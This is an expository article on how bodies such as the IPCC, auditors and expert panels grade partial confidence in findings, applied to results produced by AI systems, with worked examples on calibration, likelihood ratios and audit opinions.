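# Graded confidence statements for partly endorsing AI findings

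## What a graded statement says that approval does not

In a graded statement, an organisation publicly places a result on a defined scale of support instead of approving or rejecting it. Climate scientists, auditors and writers of medical guidelines have issued such statements for decades. The practice now matters for AI findings, which are results (such as proofs, estimates, predictions or analyses) whose reasoning came mainly from an AI system. People often cannot fully check these findings, yet governments, companies and other researchers want to know whether they can rely on them. They turn to an issuing body, which is the panel, firm, agency or society that publishes a statement about the finding under its own name.

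An issuing body that can only approve or refuse a finding must either claim to know more than it does or reject a result that is probably right, and readers may take a refusal as a sign that somebody found an error. Bodies can also reach very different conclusions about the same finding. After an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), while the Association for Human Mathematics held that no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty (*AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

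Mathematicians faced this problem before AI, when Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, to the *Annals of Mathematics*. Part of the proof consisted of long computer calculations. According to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, the panel of twelve referees reported in 2003 that they were "99% certain" the proof was sound but could not verify all of the calculations. This was a fair graded statement, with a probability and a gap in the checking. The journal planned to print a caveat with the paper but later dropped it, which reduced the referees' statement to a plain approval. Refusing the paper would have been worse, since Hales and a team of collaborators later confirmed the result with a formal proof, in which a computer checked every step.

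The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) tells assessors who follow a standard procedure to respect any requirement that their conclusion be unqualified. An agency under such a requirement can still grade the evidence internally, but somebody has to decide beforehand which grade is good enough for approval.

### The parts of a graded statement

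An invented case shows what such a statement contains. A railway company wants to run heavier trains. It has an AI system analyse the records of 400 old bridges, and the result is that every one of them can carry axle loads of 25 tonnes, up from 22. The company asks the safety regulator to vouch for this. The regulator's engineers have time to recalculate 40 bridges, which they pick at random, and they find no mistakes. Their statement would have five parts:

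- The exact claim: any given bridge on the list can carry 25 tonnes per axle. The regulator does not claim that all 400 can.
- The grade: at least 95% probable, provided that the corrosion records are right.
- The basis, meaning the evidence and checking on which the grade rests: engineers recalculated 40 bridges and agreed with the AI result each time.
- What they left unchecked: the other 360 bridges, and the corrosion records for all 400, which the engineers took as given.
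- What the grade permits: the company may run heavier trains over the 40 recalculated bridges at reduced speed until an inspector has measured the corrosion afresh. The old limit stays in force on the rest.

If 27 of the 400 bridges were too weak, a random sample of 40 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The engineers therefore have good reason to believe that any single bridge is strong enough, but rather little reason to believe that all 400 are. If the regulator had simply approved the analysis, it would have vouched for both claims.

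Existing advice on communicating evidence asks for much the same parts. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* (2025) suggests that authors state what they know, what they do not know, what further research could find out, and what precautions people can take in the meantime. It also suggests warning that early recommendations may change. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind the American intelligence agencies, go further than such a warning and say that analysts should, where appropriate, name the signs that would alter how uncertain they are. For the bridges, one such sign would be a single error in the next batch of recalculations.

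### Probability and basis

A claim's probability is different from how well anyone has examined it, and most of the difficulty in grading comes from this difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with two coins. One is known to be fair, and an observer has seen about half of a hundred tosses land heads. The other has never been tossed and may favour either side. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. Experience supports that number for the fair coin, but for the untested coin it reflects only the lack of any reason to prefer heads to tails. The untested coin lacks what the economist J. M. Keynes called "weight". He observed that new relevant evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability.

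The difference shows when more evidence comes in, because a probability with a strong basis is harder to shift. Suppose that every possible bias of the untested coin is equally plausible at the start. One head then raises the probability of another from 50% to 67%, and ten heads in a row raise it to 92%. Under the same assumption, if a coin has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises the probability from 50% to 50.5%, and ten more in a row raise it to about 54%.

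The difference between the two coins arguably doesn't matter for a single bet that cannot wait, since both pay out half the time as far as anyone can tell. (Many people would still rather bet on the fair one, and philosophers disagree about whether that preference is rational.) It matters a good deal when there is time for another toss, because a few tosses of the untested coin could change the bettor's mind completely, while more tosses of the fair coin would be wasted effort. The reader of a graded statement often has time for more checking. "Seventy per cent, after a year of checking" is a reason to decide now, while "seventy per cent, after an afternoon" is a reason to check further first, if the decision can wait.

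Some philosophers would express this difference by replacing the single number with a range, which would be exactly 50% for the fair coin and anything from 0 to 100% for the untested one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the width of the range is a flawed measure of how much evidence there is. If one witness reports that the coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it favours tails, the range is still wide even though there is now more evidence. An issuing body does better to describe the basis for its confidence in words, because readers need to know whether nobody checked or two checkers disagreed.

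*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the same distinction a more practical form. It calls doubt about the claim itself direct uncertainty, and doubt about the quality of the underlying knowledge indirect uncertainty. In one of its examples, a medical review estimated that a cancer immunotherapy cut the risk of dying in a given period by 6%, with a range from a 17% cut to a 6% increase, and rated the evidence as high quality. A reader who saw only the range might conclude that the treatment had not been studied carefully. With the rating as well, the reader learns that good studies found little or no benefit.

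Readers can confuse how good the evidence is with what it shows when an institution doesn't state the two separately. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to cancer to be about equally good for both. As van der Bles and colleagues note, the public easily takes this to mean that they are equally dangerous. American intelligence agencies had a milder version of the problem. A National Intelligence University paper describes how assessments that put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence confused senior officials. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence allows analysts to give both, but only in separate sentences.

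The grade and its basis are not entirely separate. Van der Bles and colleagues also describe experiments in which experts turned their doubts about weak medical studies into estimates of likely bias, and statisticians widened the published ranges to match. This moves part of the basis into the grade. It seems sensible where experts can estimate the effect of a weakness, though readers then have to accept the experts' judgement as a number. In the bridge case, nobody has examined the corrosion records, so the engineers would have little information for such an estimate.

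### Calibration

A stated probability is useful only if the body stating it has some record of being right. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. The table gives an invented record for a panel that has issued 110 graded statements, each of which has since proved true or false.

| Stated probability | Statements issued | Proved true | Share true |
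|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

At 60% and 80% confidence, the panel was right about as often as it said it would be. But of its 40 statements at 95%, ten were wrong when only about two should have been, so its "95%" deserved no more trust than its "80%". Readers and the panel can correct for this once they know it.

Small numbers limit what anyone can learn from such a table. With only 20 statements at 60%, a perfectly calibrated panel could easily see anything from 8 to 16 of them come true, so the exact match in the top row is partly luck. Chance would almost never produce the shortfall in the bottom row. A panel can also be perfectly calibrated without helping readers decide which claims to believe, by answering "50%" to every question in a field where half of all claims are true. And some findings, such as a projection for the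 year 2100, will not be settled in time to be counted.

Still, a body that only approves or rejects cannot build up this kind of record. If five of its hundred approvals turn out wrong, nobody can tell whether that is better or worse than it intended, because it never stated a failure rate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives a related reason for plain wording, which is that others can assess a clear judgement for accuracy once the facts are known. A body that issues graded statements could also test its descriptions of basis, by checking whether the probabilities it called well founded moved less than the others as new evidence arrived.

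### Odds and likelihood ratios

Checking a finding should change its probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

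Suppose that one in ten of an AI system's suggestions for new drug targets has held up in the past, so that a fresh suggestion starts at 1 to 9. A laboratory has a quick test that 90% of correct suggestions pass, and 10% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90 divided by 10, which is 9:

1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds.

The suggestion now has a 50% chance of being correct. Of 100 suggestions, 10 are correct and 90 are wrong. Nine from each group pass, so half of the 18 that pass are correct.

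Many people would have guessed 90%, since the test catches nine wrong suggestions in ten. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. In the courtroom version that Van der Bles and colleagues give, a DNA profile would match a random person one time in 10 million, but that does not mean the suspect has a one in 10 million chance of being innocent. That chance also depends on the odds before the test. If an issuing body reports a passed check without any starting odds, readers may make the same mistake.

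A second test with the same ratio would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, but only if it is independent of the first. Independence is a concern when one AI system reviews the work of another, or when two reviewers use the same model, because both tests may miss the same errors. Suppose 80% of the wrong suggestions that passed the first test also pass the second, compared with 90% of the correct ones. The second pass then has a ratio of only 1.125 and raises the probability from 50% to 53%.

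The likelihood ratio also depends on evidence. In the DNA case, the figure of 10 million is only as reliable as the database behind it and the laboratory's precautions against contamination. For AI findings, the equivalent would be a count of how many right and wrong results a given check has passed, and without that count the ratio is a guess. Publishing the ratio alongside the final probability still helps readers, because they can apply it to their own starting odds. A specialist who started at even odds instead of 1 to 9 can multiply by 9 and arrive at 90%.

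### What a grade can apply to

So far the grade has applied to the finding, but an issuing body may also grade its own checking or the action it recommends, and readers can easily mistake one for another. In the bridge case, the regulator thinks the claim very probable, admits that its checking was thin, and gives cautious advice. By contrast, engineers who think a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing under its present traffic will firmly recommend closing it at once, even though they believe it probably won't collapse. Someone who reads "we strongly recommend closure" as "we strongly believe it will collapse" has misread them.

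The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, kept these things apart in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It first reported the AI company Anthropic's claim to have found a new way for quantum computers to attack certain encryption problems. It then gave its own view, that the attack at present falls far short of breaking the American standards, and disclosed in a note that it had used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would require. It put its recommendations to users and standards agencies under a separate heading.

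Six cases show how issuing bodies have handled these choices. Three come from the fields with the longest practice in partial endorsement: the calibrated language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), auditors' opinions on company accounts, and the grading of evidence in medical guidelines. The fourth is clinical genetics, where geneticists already give AI predictions a numerical weight. The last two are the statements on the Riemann hypothesis and the cryptographers' assessment, where mathematicians and cryptographers had two weeks or less to take a position on an AI finding.

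## The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change. Its volunteer authors read the published literature and write long reports on what it supports. The 195 member governments then approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers ways to limit emissions. Some of the thousands of findings in a report have far better support than others, so the authors grade the important ones.

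*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two scales for grading findings. Confidence is a judgement, in words, of how valid a finding is. Likelihood is a probability, which authors usually express in a fixed set of terms. Authors grade most findings on one scale or the other.

### From evidence to a grade

A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results. The team also rates the degree of agreement as "low", "medium" or "high".

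A team can then combine its ratings of evidence and agreement into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but there is no fixed conversion, so two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also insist that confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number.

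What the team may publish depends on the ratings:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, it gives a level of confidence or a probability.
- With robust evidence or high agreement but not both, it does the same if it can. Otherwise it prints the ratings themselves, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, it prints only the ratings.

These rules don't cover three of the nine possible combinations, including medium evidence with medium agreement, so authors have had to decide those cases themselves.

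The likelihood terms have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is virtually certain is also likely, and "likely" gives only a minimum probability. Authors who know more should give a narrower range or a full probability distribution. They may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. The untested coin in the previous section would break this rule, because its 50% reflects no knowledge of the coin. An IPCC author would have to report limited evidence instead.

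IPCC authors may give a probability only if they know enough about the quantity. Suppose the quantity is a river's summer flow in 2050. If nobody understands what controls the flow, the authors may report only the evidence and agreement. If they know the flow will fall but have at best a rough idea of how much, they can add a level of confidence. If they can give a range, such as a fall of 10 to 30%, they may attach a probability to that range. If they can work out a full probability distribution, or the probability of an event such as the river running dry, they should give it, provided their confidence is high or very high.

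Authors who meet this condition don't have to say so. A "very likely" on its own in an IPCC report therefore implies high confidence, but a reader who hasn't seen the guidance note can't know that.

Whatever grade they choose, authors must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter, explaining how they judged the evidence and agreement. This account contains most of what the previous section called the basis. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, so they suggest that each author write down an opinion before the discussion starts. They also advise grading two findings separately if one depends on the other.

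### One finding from the Sixth Assessment

In 2021 Working Group I concluded that the land surface was virtually certain to continue warming more than the ocean surface, and likely to warm 1.4 to 1.7 times as much. The guidance sets out a few steps for reaching these grades.

Three main lines of evidence support the claim that land warms more than the ocean surface. Temperature records show that by the 2010s the land had warmed by about 1.6°C since the late nineteenth century and the ocean surface by about 0.9°C. The physical explanation is that dry land cannot shed heat through evaporation as freely as the sea can. Climate models from many research groups also produce this contrast. The evidence is robust and agreement is high, so the IPCC could have reported only "very high confidence". Because it could also estimate the claim's probability, it instead called the claim "virtually certain",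 meaning a probability of 99% or more, and left the level of confidence unstated.

The claim about the ratio is more exact and has a weaker grade. "Likely" leaves up to a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside 1.4 to 1.7. A single grade for the whole sentence would have overstated what was known about the ratio or understated what was known about the direction.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming. At the meeting where governments approved the summary, a German delegate asked why the authors had not done so here. According to O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022), they answered that in the near term, or if the world warms only a little, natural variability can be large enough to hide the difference for a while. The one per cent of doubt reflected this physical possibility.

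Saudi Arabia's delegation, by contrast, objected to the statement that humans have "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. Delegates agreed to keep the word but narrow the claim to the atmosphere, ocean and land. O'Reilly argues that the Saudi delegation used the grading language to slow the meeting and cast doubt on any statement without a number attached. A body that publishes grades should expect such tactics from parties who dislike its findings. The compromise was still a fairly good result, because it reduced the claim's scope without weakening it.

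### From the Third Assessment to the Seventh

The IPCC first tried to standardise its language for uncertainty in the Third Assessment (2001). Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the guidance, and only Working Groups I and II took it up. For the Fourth Assessment, IPCC (2005) guidance covered all three groups but let each choose the approach that suited its literature. It still defined confidence numerically, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being right.

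In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that all three working groups adopt Working Group III's practice of describing the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. The guidance note that followed in 2010 stopped defining confidence numerically. One aim, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), was to distinguish the different measures more clearly.

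The IPCC left the note unchanged so that readers could compare the Sixth Assessment with the Fifth. The note is still in use for the Seventh. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) cites the 2010 note as the source of the confidence statements. A group of scientists prepared that document for workshops in February, and the panel has not endorsed it. Experts reviewed Working Group I's first full draft between August and October, and the final synthesis is due by late 2029 (IPCC, 2026), when the scales will be 19 years old.

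### How consistently authors apply the scales

In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood counted the graded terms in the full chapters and summaries of three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. Janzwood then interviewed 14 people who had either helped write the land and ocean reports or were members of the IPCC's leadership responsible for training the authors.

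Graded terms have become much more common. The summaries of the Fourth Assessment averaged 4.3 a page, while those of the land and ocean reports had about 11. Most are now confidence levels, which made up 79% of the graded terms in the 1.5°C summary, 94% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary. The choice of scale also depends on who is writing. Of the 1.5°C report's authors with a background in Working Group I, 42% worked on one chapter, which contained 71% of the report's likelihood terms.

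More worryingly, the summaries leave out much of the chapters' information about uncertainty. Ratings of evidence and agreement are common in the chapters, but the 1.5°C summary had none, and they made up no more than 1.5% of the terms in the other two. Policymakers mostly read the summaries, so they see the grade without the basis for it. Low-confidence findings also nearly disappear. IPCC authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments want to hear what scientists know. Those reasons are understandable, but someone who reads only the summary will think climate science is more settled than the chapters show.

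Authors also disagree about what a level of confidence adds to the ratings of evidence and agreement. Most of those interviewed converted one into the other, so that medium evidence and medium agreement made medium confidence. Two thought that rating evidence and agreement is a comment on the literature, while stating a level of confidence means "owning" the judgement and accepting blame if it proves wrong. The guidance note does not mention this distinction, but it matters for partial endorsement because a panel can accurately describe the evidence for an AI finding without endorsing the finding at all.

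Some of the inconsistency has mundane causes. Authors write these reports in evenings and at weekends, and some teams add the grades at the end. One author was strongly encouraged to end every section with a graded sentence. The land report says that large shifts in crops "will likely be necessary" without attaching a probability to "likely". Fourteen interviews are a small sample, and only two of the interviewees had worked on a Working Group I report, so physical scientists may well have fewer of these problems. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from several disciplines and found that physical scientists knew the guidance note better and followed it more often.

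In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make the grading easier to repeat. They argue that confidence statements often come from expert judgement that nobody else could reproduce. Their proposal covers studies that measure what a policy achieved after it took effect. Authors grading a finding would take their evidence from systematic reviews, which search for and appraise all the relevant studies by a published method, and would follow interim steps where no such review exists. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 note, co-wrote the proposal.

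An earlier version by Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, borrowed from GRADE, the system that many medical guideline panels use. It helps authors define the question, summarise the evidence in a structured way, rate its certainty and record their reasons. For a carbon tax, IPCC authors might ask how far such taxes cut emissions from power stations within five years, list every study with its weaknesses, and explain how those weaknesses affected the grade. Two teams could still differ over how much a weakness matters, but a reader could see exactly where they disagreed. The main obstacle is probably that IPCC authors would need far more systematic reviews than they have now.

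### What readers take the words to mean

Readers interpret likelihood words differently, even when an author uses them consistently. Some people think an "unlikely" event has a 5% chance of happening, and others think 50%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how people understand these terms, using sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. American readers consistently read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their answers varied with their politics and their views on climate change. The researchers then repeated the study with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same shift towards 50% almost everywhere. Readers did better when each term came with a numerical range. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the study had 10,000 participants and that 27% understood the words as the IPCC meant them, compared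 with 40% when the numbers were included.

Errors of this size can change decisions. Suppose scientists call a flood "very likely" and it would do £10 million of damage. The town could prevent this by spending £7 million on a barrier. At 90%, the expected damage is £9 million and the barrier is worth building. A councillor who takes "very likely" to mean 65% would expect £6.5 million of damage and vote against the barrier.

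Printing numbers next to the words takes little effort, and the experiments give a good reason to do it every time. It only partly solves the problem, since most people still misread the terms. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC also let authors narrow the range when their data allow it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "Likely (65%–75%)". The guidance note already recommends exact ranges over words where there is enough information, but the table of terms has not changed.

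Wording can also affect trust. A University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents found that certain words the IPCC uses lead people to think scientists are divided or their predictions are extreme (*How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust*, 2025).

### The dispute over confidence and likelihood

Most academic criticism of the scheme concerns how its two scales relate. The ocean report stated that Arctic sea ice extent had "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. Janzwood uses this sentence to explain two readings of the scheme that the philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich had distinguished.

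On one reading, "very likely" expresses how strongly the authors believe the ice shrank, "very high confidence" would have meant much the same thing, and the authors pick whichever scale suits their evidence. On the other reading, "very likely" reports the result of a statistical analysis or a model, and the authors still have to judge how far to trust it. A finding could then be very likely according to a model in which the authors have little confidence.

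The guidance note gives some support to both readings. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to use either scale for a well-supported finding, as though the two were interchangeable. Yet they also require high confidence before authors state the probability of an event, which would make no sense if confidence and probability were the same. Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed took the second reading, but one clearly stated the first.

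The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object to separating confidence from likelihood. They argue that if probability means a degree of belief, then confidence that a claim is true is already a probability, and the IPCC has no good reason for refusing to put a number on it. In one reply, the philosopher Eric Winsberg takes confidence to describe how resilient a probability is, which is close to the difference between the fair coin and the untested one. His reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it applies confidence to the probability, whereas the guidance note defines it as confidence in the finding.

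Dethier (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that no single meaning of probability fits all of the IPCC's likelihoods. Some come from Bayesian statistics, which start from prior odds and update them. Others come from frequentist statistics, which describe how often a method would give the right answer over many repetitions. Dethier concludes that "likely" expresses only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method of scoring. If so, the councillor in the flood example has to decide whether the method deserves trust before multiplying the damage by 90%.

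In practice, even people who write IPCC reports let one scale influence the other. The ocean report's glacier projections came from models that the writing team considered rather simple, so the team dropped the likelihood term and wrote "medium confidence" instead. One member admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Kause and colleagues found that experts gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it was paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence".

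Critics have suggested several changes. Katharine Mach and colleagues would replace the confidence scale with a five-level rating of "scientific understanding". Another proposal, which Janzwood also discusses, ties confidence to the width of a probability range. Suppose the chance that a glacier will vanish by 2100 is between 90 and 95% according to the models the authors trust most, and between 80 and 97% when they include some less trusted models. They could then report 90–95% with medium confidence, or 80–97% with high confidence. This gives each scale a clear purpose, but it requires the authors to say which models belong in which group, and many findings are not based on models.

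Janzwood prefers a smaller change, in which authors would name the model or analysis behind each likelihood and add a level of confidence in the finding itself. One interviewee thought that two grades on one claim would confuse everybody. Putting the grades in separate sentences, as the American intelligence agencies require, would meet much of that objection. An issuing body that vouches for an AI finding has particular reason to follow Janzwood, because the AI system may supply its own probability, and readers need to know whether "90%" is the system's figure or the panel's.

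### Applying the scales to AI-produced research

The IPCC already assesses much work that depends on AI. Its background material notes that climate models, satellite data and the research literature increasingly rely on machine learning. A literature in which AI systems produce most of the analyses would go further, and would make both "evidence" and "agreement" harder to judge.

A future report might draw on 60 papers about whether 2°C of warming will reduce wheat harvests in some region. AI systems carried out the analysis in 50 of them, all using the same satellite record, and 48 of those project a decline. People wrote the other ten, using field trials and harvest statistics, and seven of those project a decline. By a simple count, 55 of the 60 papers, or 92%, project a decline. This looks like robust evidence with high agreement, and somebody might even turn the 92% into "very likely".

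The guidance note partly protects against this by asking for independent lines of evidence. Here there are three: the satellite record, the field trials and the harvest statistics. Fifty analyses of one record add much less than fifty independent analyses would, especially as AI systems can share the same errors. A careful team would probably choose medium evidence and medium agreement, and then medium confidence. The team could not then write "very likely", since high confidence is needed before giving the probability of an event. Even with high confidence, it could not use the share of papers that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true.

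Counting papers is a poor way to measure evidence, and it becomes much worse when papers take almost no effort to produce. According to the IPCC background material, the climate literature already doubles every five or six years. The material also raises the possibility that bad actors could manipulate AI screening tools to promote weak papers. For AI-produced research, it would make more sense to count separate data sources and methods, and to rate quality partly by whether anybody has rerun the analysis. Rerunning it may be difficult, however, because companies withdraw their models. The background material raises the question of how a finding that a model generated in 2026 could be reproduced in 2029.

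"Agreement" can mean agreement in the literature, as the background material describes it, or agreement among experts, as O'Reilly describes it. The difference has mattered little until now, because papers written by people normally have authors who believe them, which makes the two kinds of agreement nearly the same. But fifty AI analyses can agree with one another before any expert has formed an opinion. In the wheat example, the authors should therefore report how many specialists have examined the AI analyses and what they concluded, rather than treat agreement between the analyses as agreement among experts.

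A paper's weight should depend on how much it adds to the evidence and how well others have checked it, not on whether an AI system produced it. An AI analysis that used new soil measurements would be a fourth line of evidence, and it might be more careful than any of the ten papers by people.

The IPCC's existing rules on AI mostly cover how its own authors may use it. For the special report on cities, due in March 2027, authors may use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write the assessment, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures, and each chapter must declare its use of AI. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, stress that such choices are sociopolitical as well as technical.

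The background material also states flatly that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood. It cites research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident and specialised ones missed the reasoning behind the IPCC's levels. It attributes AI's limits, including an inability to reason about new situations, to the way these systems work, and predicts that gradual improvement will not remove them. That claim was risky in February 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November makes it hard to sustain. People can also measure and correct overconfidence. Accountability is a better reason to have people assign the grade. When the German delegate questioned "virtually certain", the authors who had chosen those words were there to defend them.

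The scales fit a single AI finding less well than they fit a literature. When a new proof or a new attack on a cipher appears, there is no body of papers to weigh and, for the first few days, hardly any expert opinion to count. Under the IPCC's rules, the finding would start with limited evidence and low agreement, and the panel could publish only those two ratings. That would be fair for an unchecked estimate but could be badly wrong for a proof, because one complete and correct check by a computer can show that a proof is valid, however few people have read it.

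## Audit opinions: qualified, adverse and disclaimed

Auditors must state that they have no opinion if they cannot get the evidence they need and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole. This rule is stricter than the IPCC's, which lets authors who know very little about a question publish a rating such as "limited evidence, low agreement".

An audit is an independent check of an organisation's financial statements, which report what it earned, owns and owes. Investors and lenders rely on these statements but cannot inspect the books, so a firm of auditors examines them and publishes an opinion. In many countries the firm follows the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes, or a national version of them. ISA 700 explains how to form an opinion, and ISA 705 explains what to do when the auditor cannot give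 a favourable one.

### The four opinions

The auditor has to decide whether the financial statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. A misstatement is a difference between what the statements report and what the accounting rules require, including omissions. It is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the statements. An auditor with enough evidence to conclude that there is no material misstatement gives an unmodified, or "clean", opinion. An immaterial problem leaves the opinion clean, according to a summary of the rules by CPA Ireland, a professional body.

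The other three opinions are "modified". The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* selects among them according to the kind of problem and how far its effects could reach:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statements contain a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

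An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, touches a substantial proportion of the statements, or concerns information that readers need to understand them at all. The standard sets no percentage, so careful auditors could disagree about borderline cases. The scheme is still current. Ireland's latest edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), has the same table.

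An invented furniture company shows how each opinion comes about. It reports a profit of £10 million and assets of £120 million, including £20 million of unsold stock. Its auditor treats any error above £500,000 as material.

- Unmodified: the auditor finds £100,000 of bills that the company forgot to record. The error is too small to matter.
- Qualified, because of a misstatement: the company values its stock at what it cost to make. Some of it has gone out of fashion and would sell for £3 million less, and the accounting rules require the lower figure. Profit before tax should be £7 million. The error is large but affects only the stock and the figures that depend on it, so the auditor accepts the statements "except for" this error and gives its size.
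- Qualified, because of missing evidence: the company appointed the auditor in February, too late to watch the December stock count at a warehouse that supposedly held £4 million of furniture. The auditor accepts the statements except for the "possible effects" of this gap.
- Adverse: the company has left out a subsidiary with £90 million of debts. Most of the main figures are wrong, and the auditor states that the accounts do not give a fair picture.
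- Disclaimer: a fire has destroyed the records of nearly all sales and purchases. The accounts may be right, but the auditor cannot tell, and therefore expresses no opinion on them.

The auditor would not need to qualify the opinion for missing the stock count if they could get the evidence another way, for example by counting the furniture in February and working back through deliveries and sales. There is a scope limitation, the auditor's term for needed evidence that could not be obtained, only if that also fails.

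An auditor needs strong evidence to give an adverse opinion, because it is a claim that the accounts are badly wrong. Auditors issue a disclaimer when they could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The distinction matters for AI findings because a body that can only approve or refuse them has to give the same refusal to a finding it has strong evidence against and to one it could not assess.

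### Keeping a disclaimer from turning into a weak endorsement

The IAASB has several rules to stop readers from taking comfort in a disclaimer. The auditor must explain why the evidence was unavailable, and must say that it was engaged to audit the accounts instead of the usual statement that it audited them. The report normally may not discuss "key audit matters", the issues that took most of the auditor's attention, because describing the work on some items in detail could make the accounts as a whole look more credible than they are. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also may not, in the same report, give a clean opinion on one item in them under the same accounting rules.

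For a qualified opinion, the IAASB also rejects the phrase "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. Readers may take "The accounts are fair, subject to the warehouse stock" as a formality, whereas "except for" makes it clear that the auditor does not vouch for the stock.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing must still report any serious errors they found. If the furniture company's auditor had discovered the unfashionable stock before the fire, the disclaimer would have had to describe it.

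The auditor must take stricter steps when the company's managers block the work, for instance by forbidding contact with customers. The auditor must first ask the managers to lift the restriction, then raise it with those who oversee them and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor must resign where the law and circumstances allow, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An AI company would be in much the same position as these managers if it asked a panel to endorse a finding but withheld the data behind it.

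### Reasonable and limited assurance

The four opinions describe how the work turned out. Before the work starts, the auditor and the client agree on how much of it the auditor will do, which accountants call the level of assurance. A normal audit aims for "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute. For many other subjects, such as a company's carbon emissions, the client can choose a lower level, called "limited" assurance.

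The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on matters other than past financial information. It defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the practitioner accepts a materially wrong report. Reasonable assurance reduces this risk to an "acceptably low" level. Limited assurance leaves a greater risk but must still raise readers' confidence by a clearly worthwhile amount. For limited assurance, practitioners may test fewer items and rely more on questioning staff and looking for unusual trends. If they find signs of a material error, they must investigate until they can resolve the matter.

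The wording of the conclusion differs too. After reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the emissions report meets the relevant rules. After limited assurance, the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) uses the wording "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report is not fairly presented. Because the value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the practitioner looked for problems, the assurance report has to summarise the work done and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

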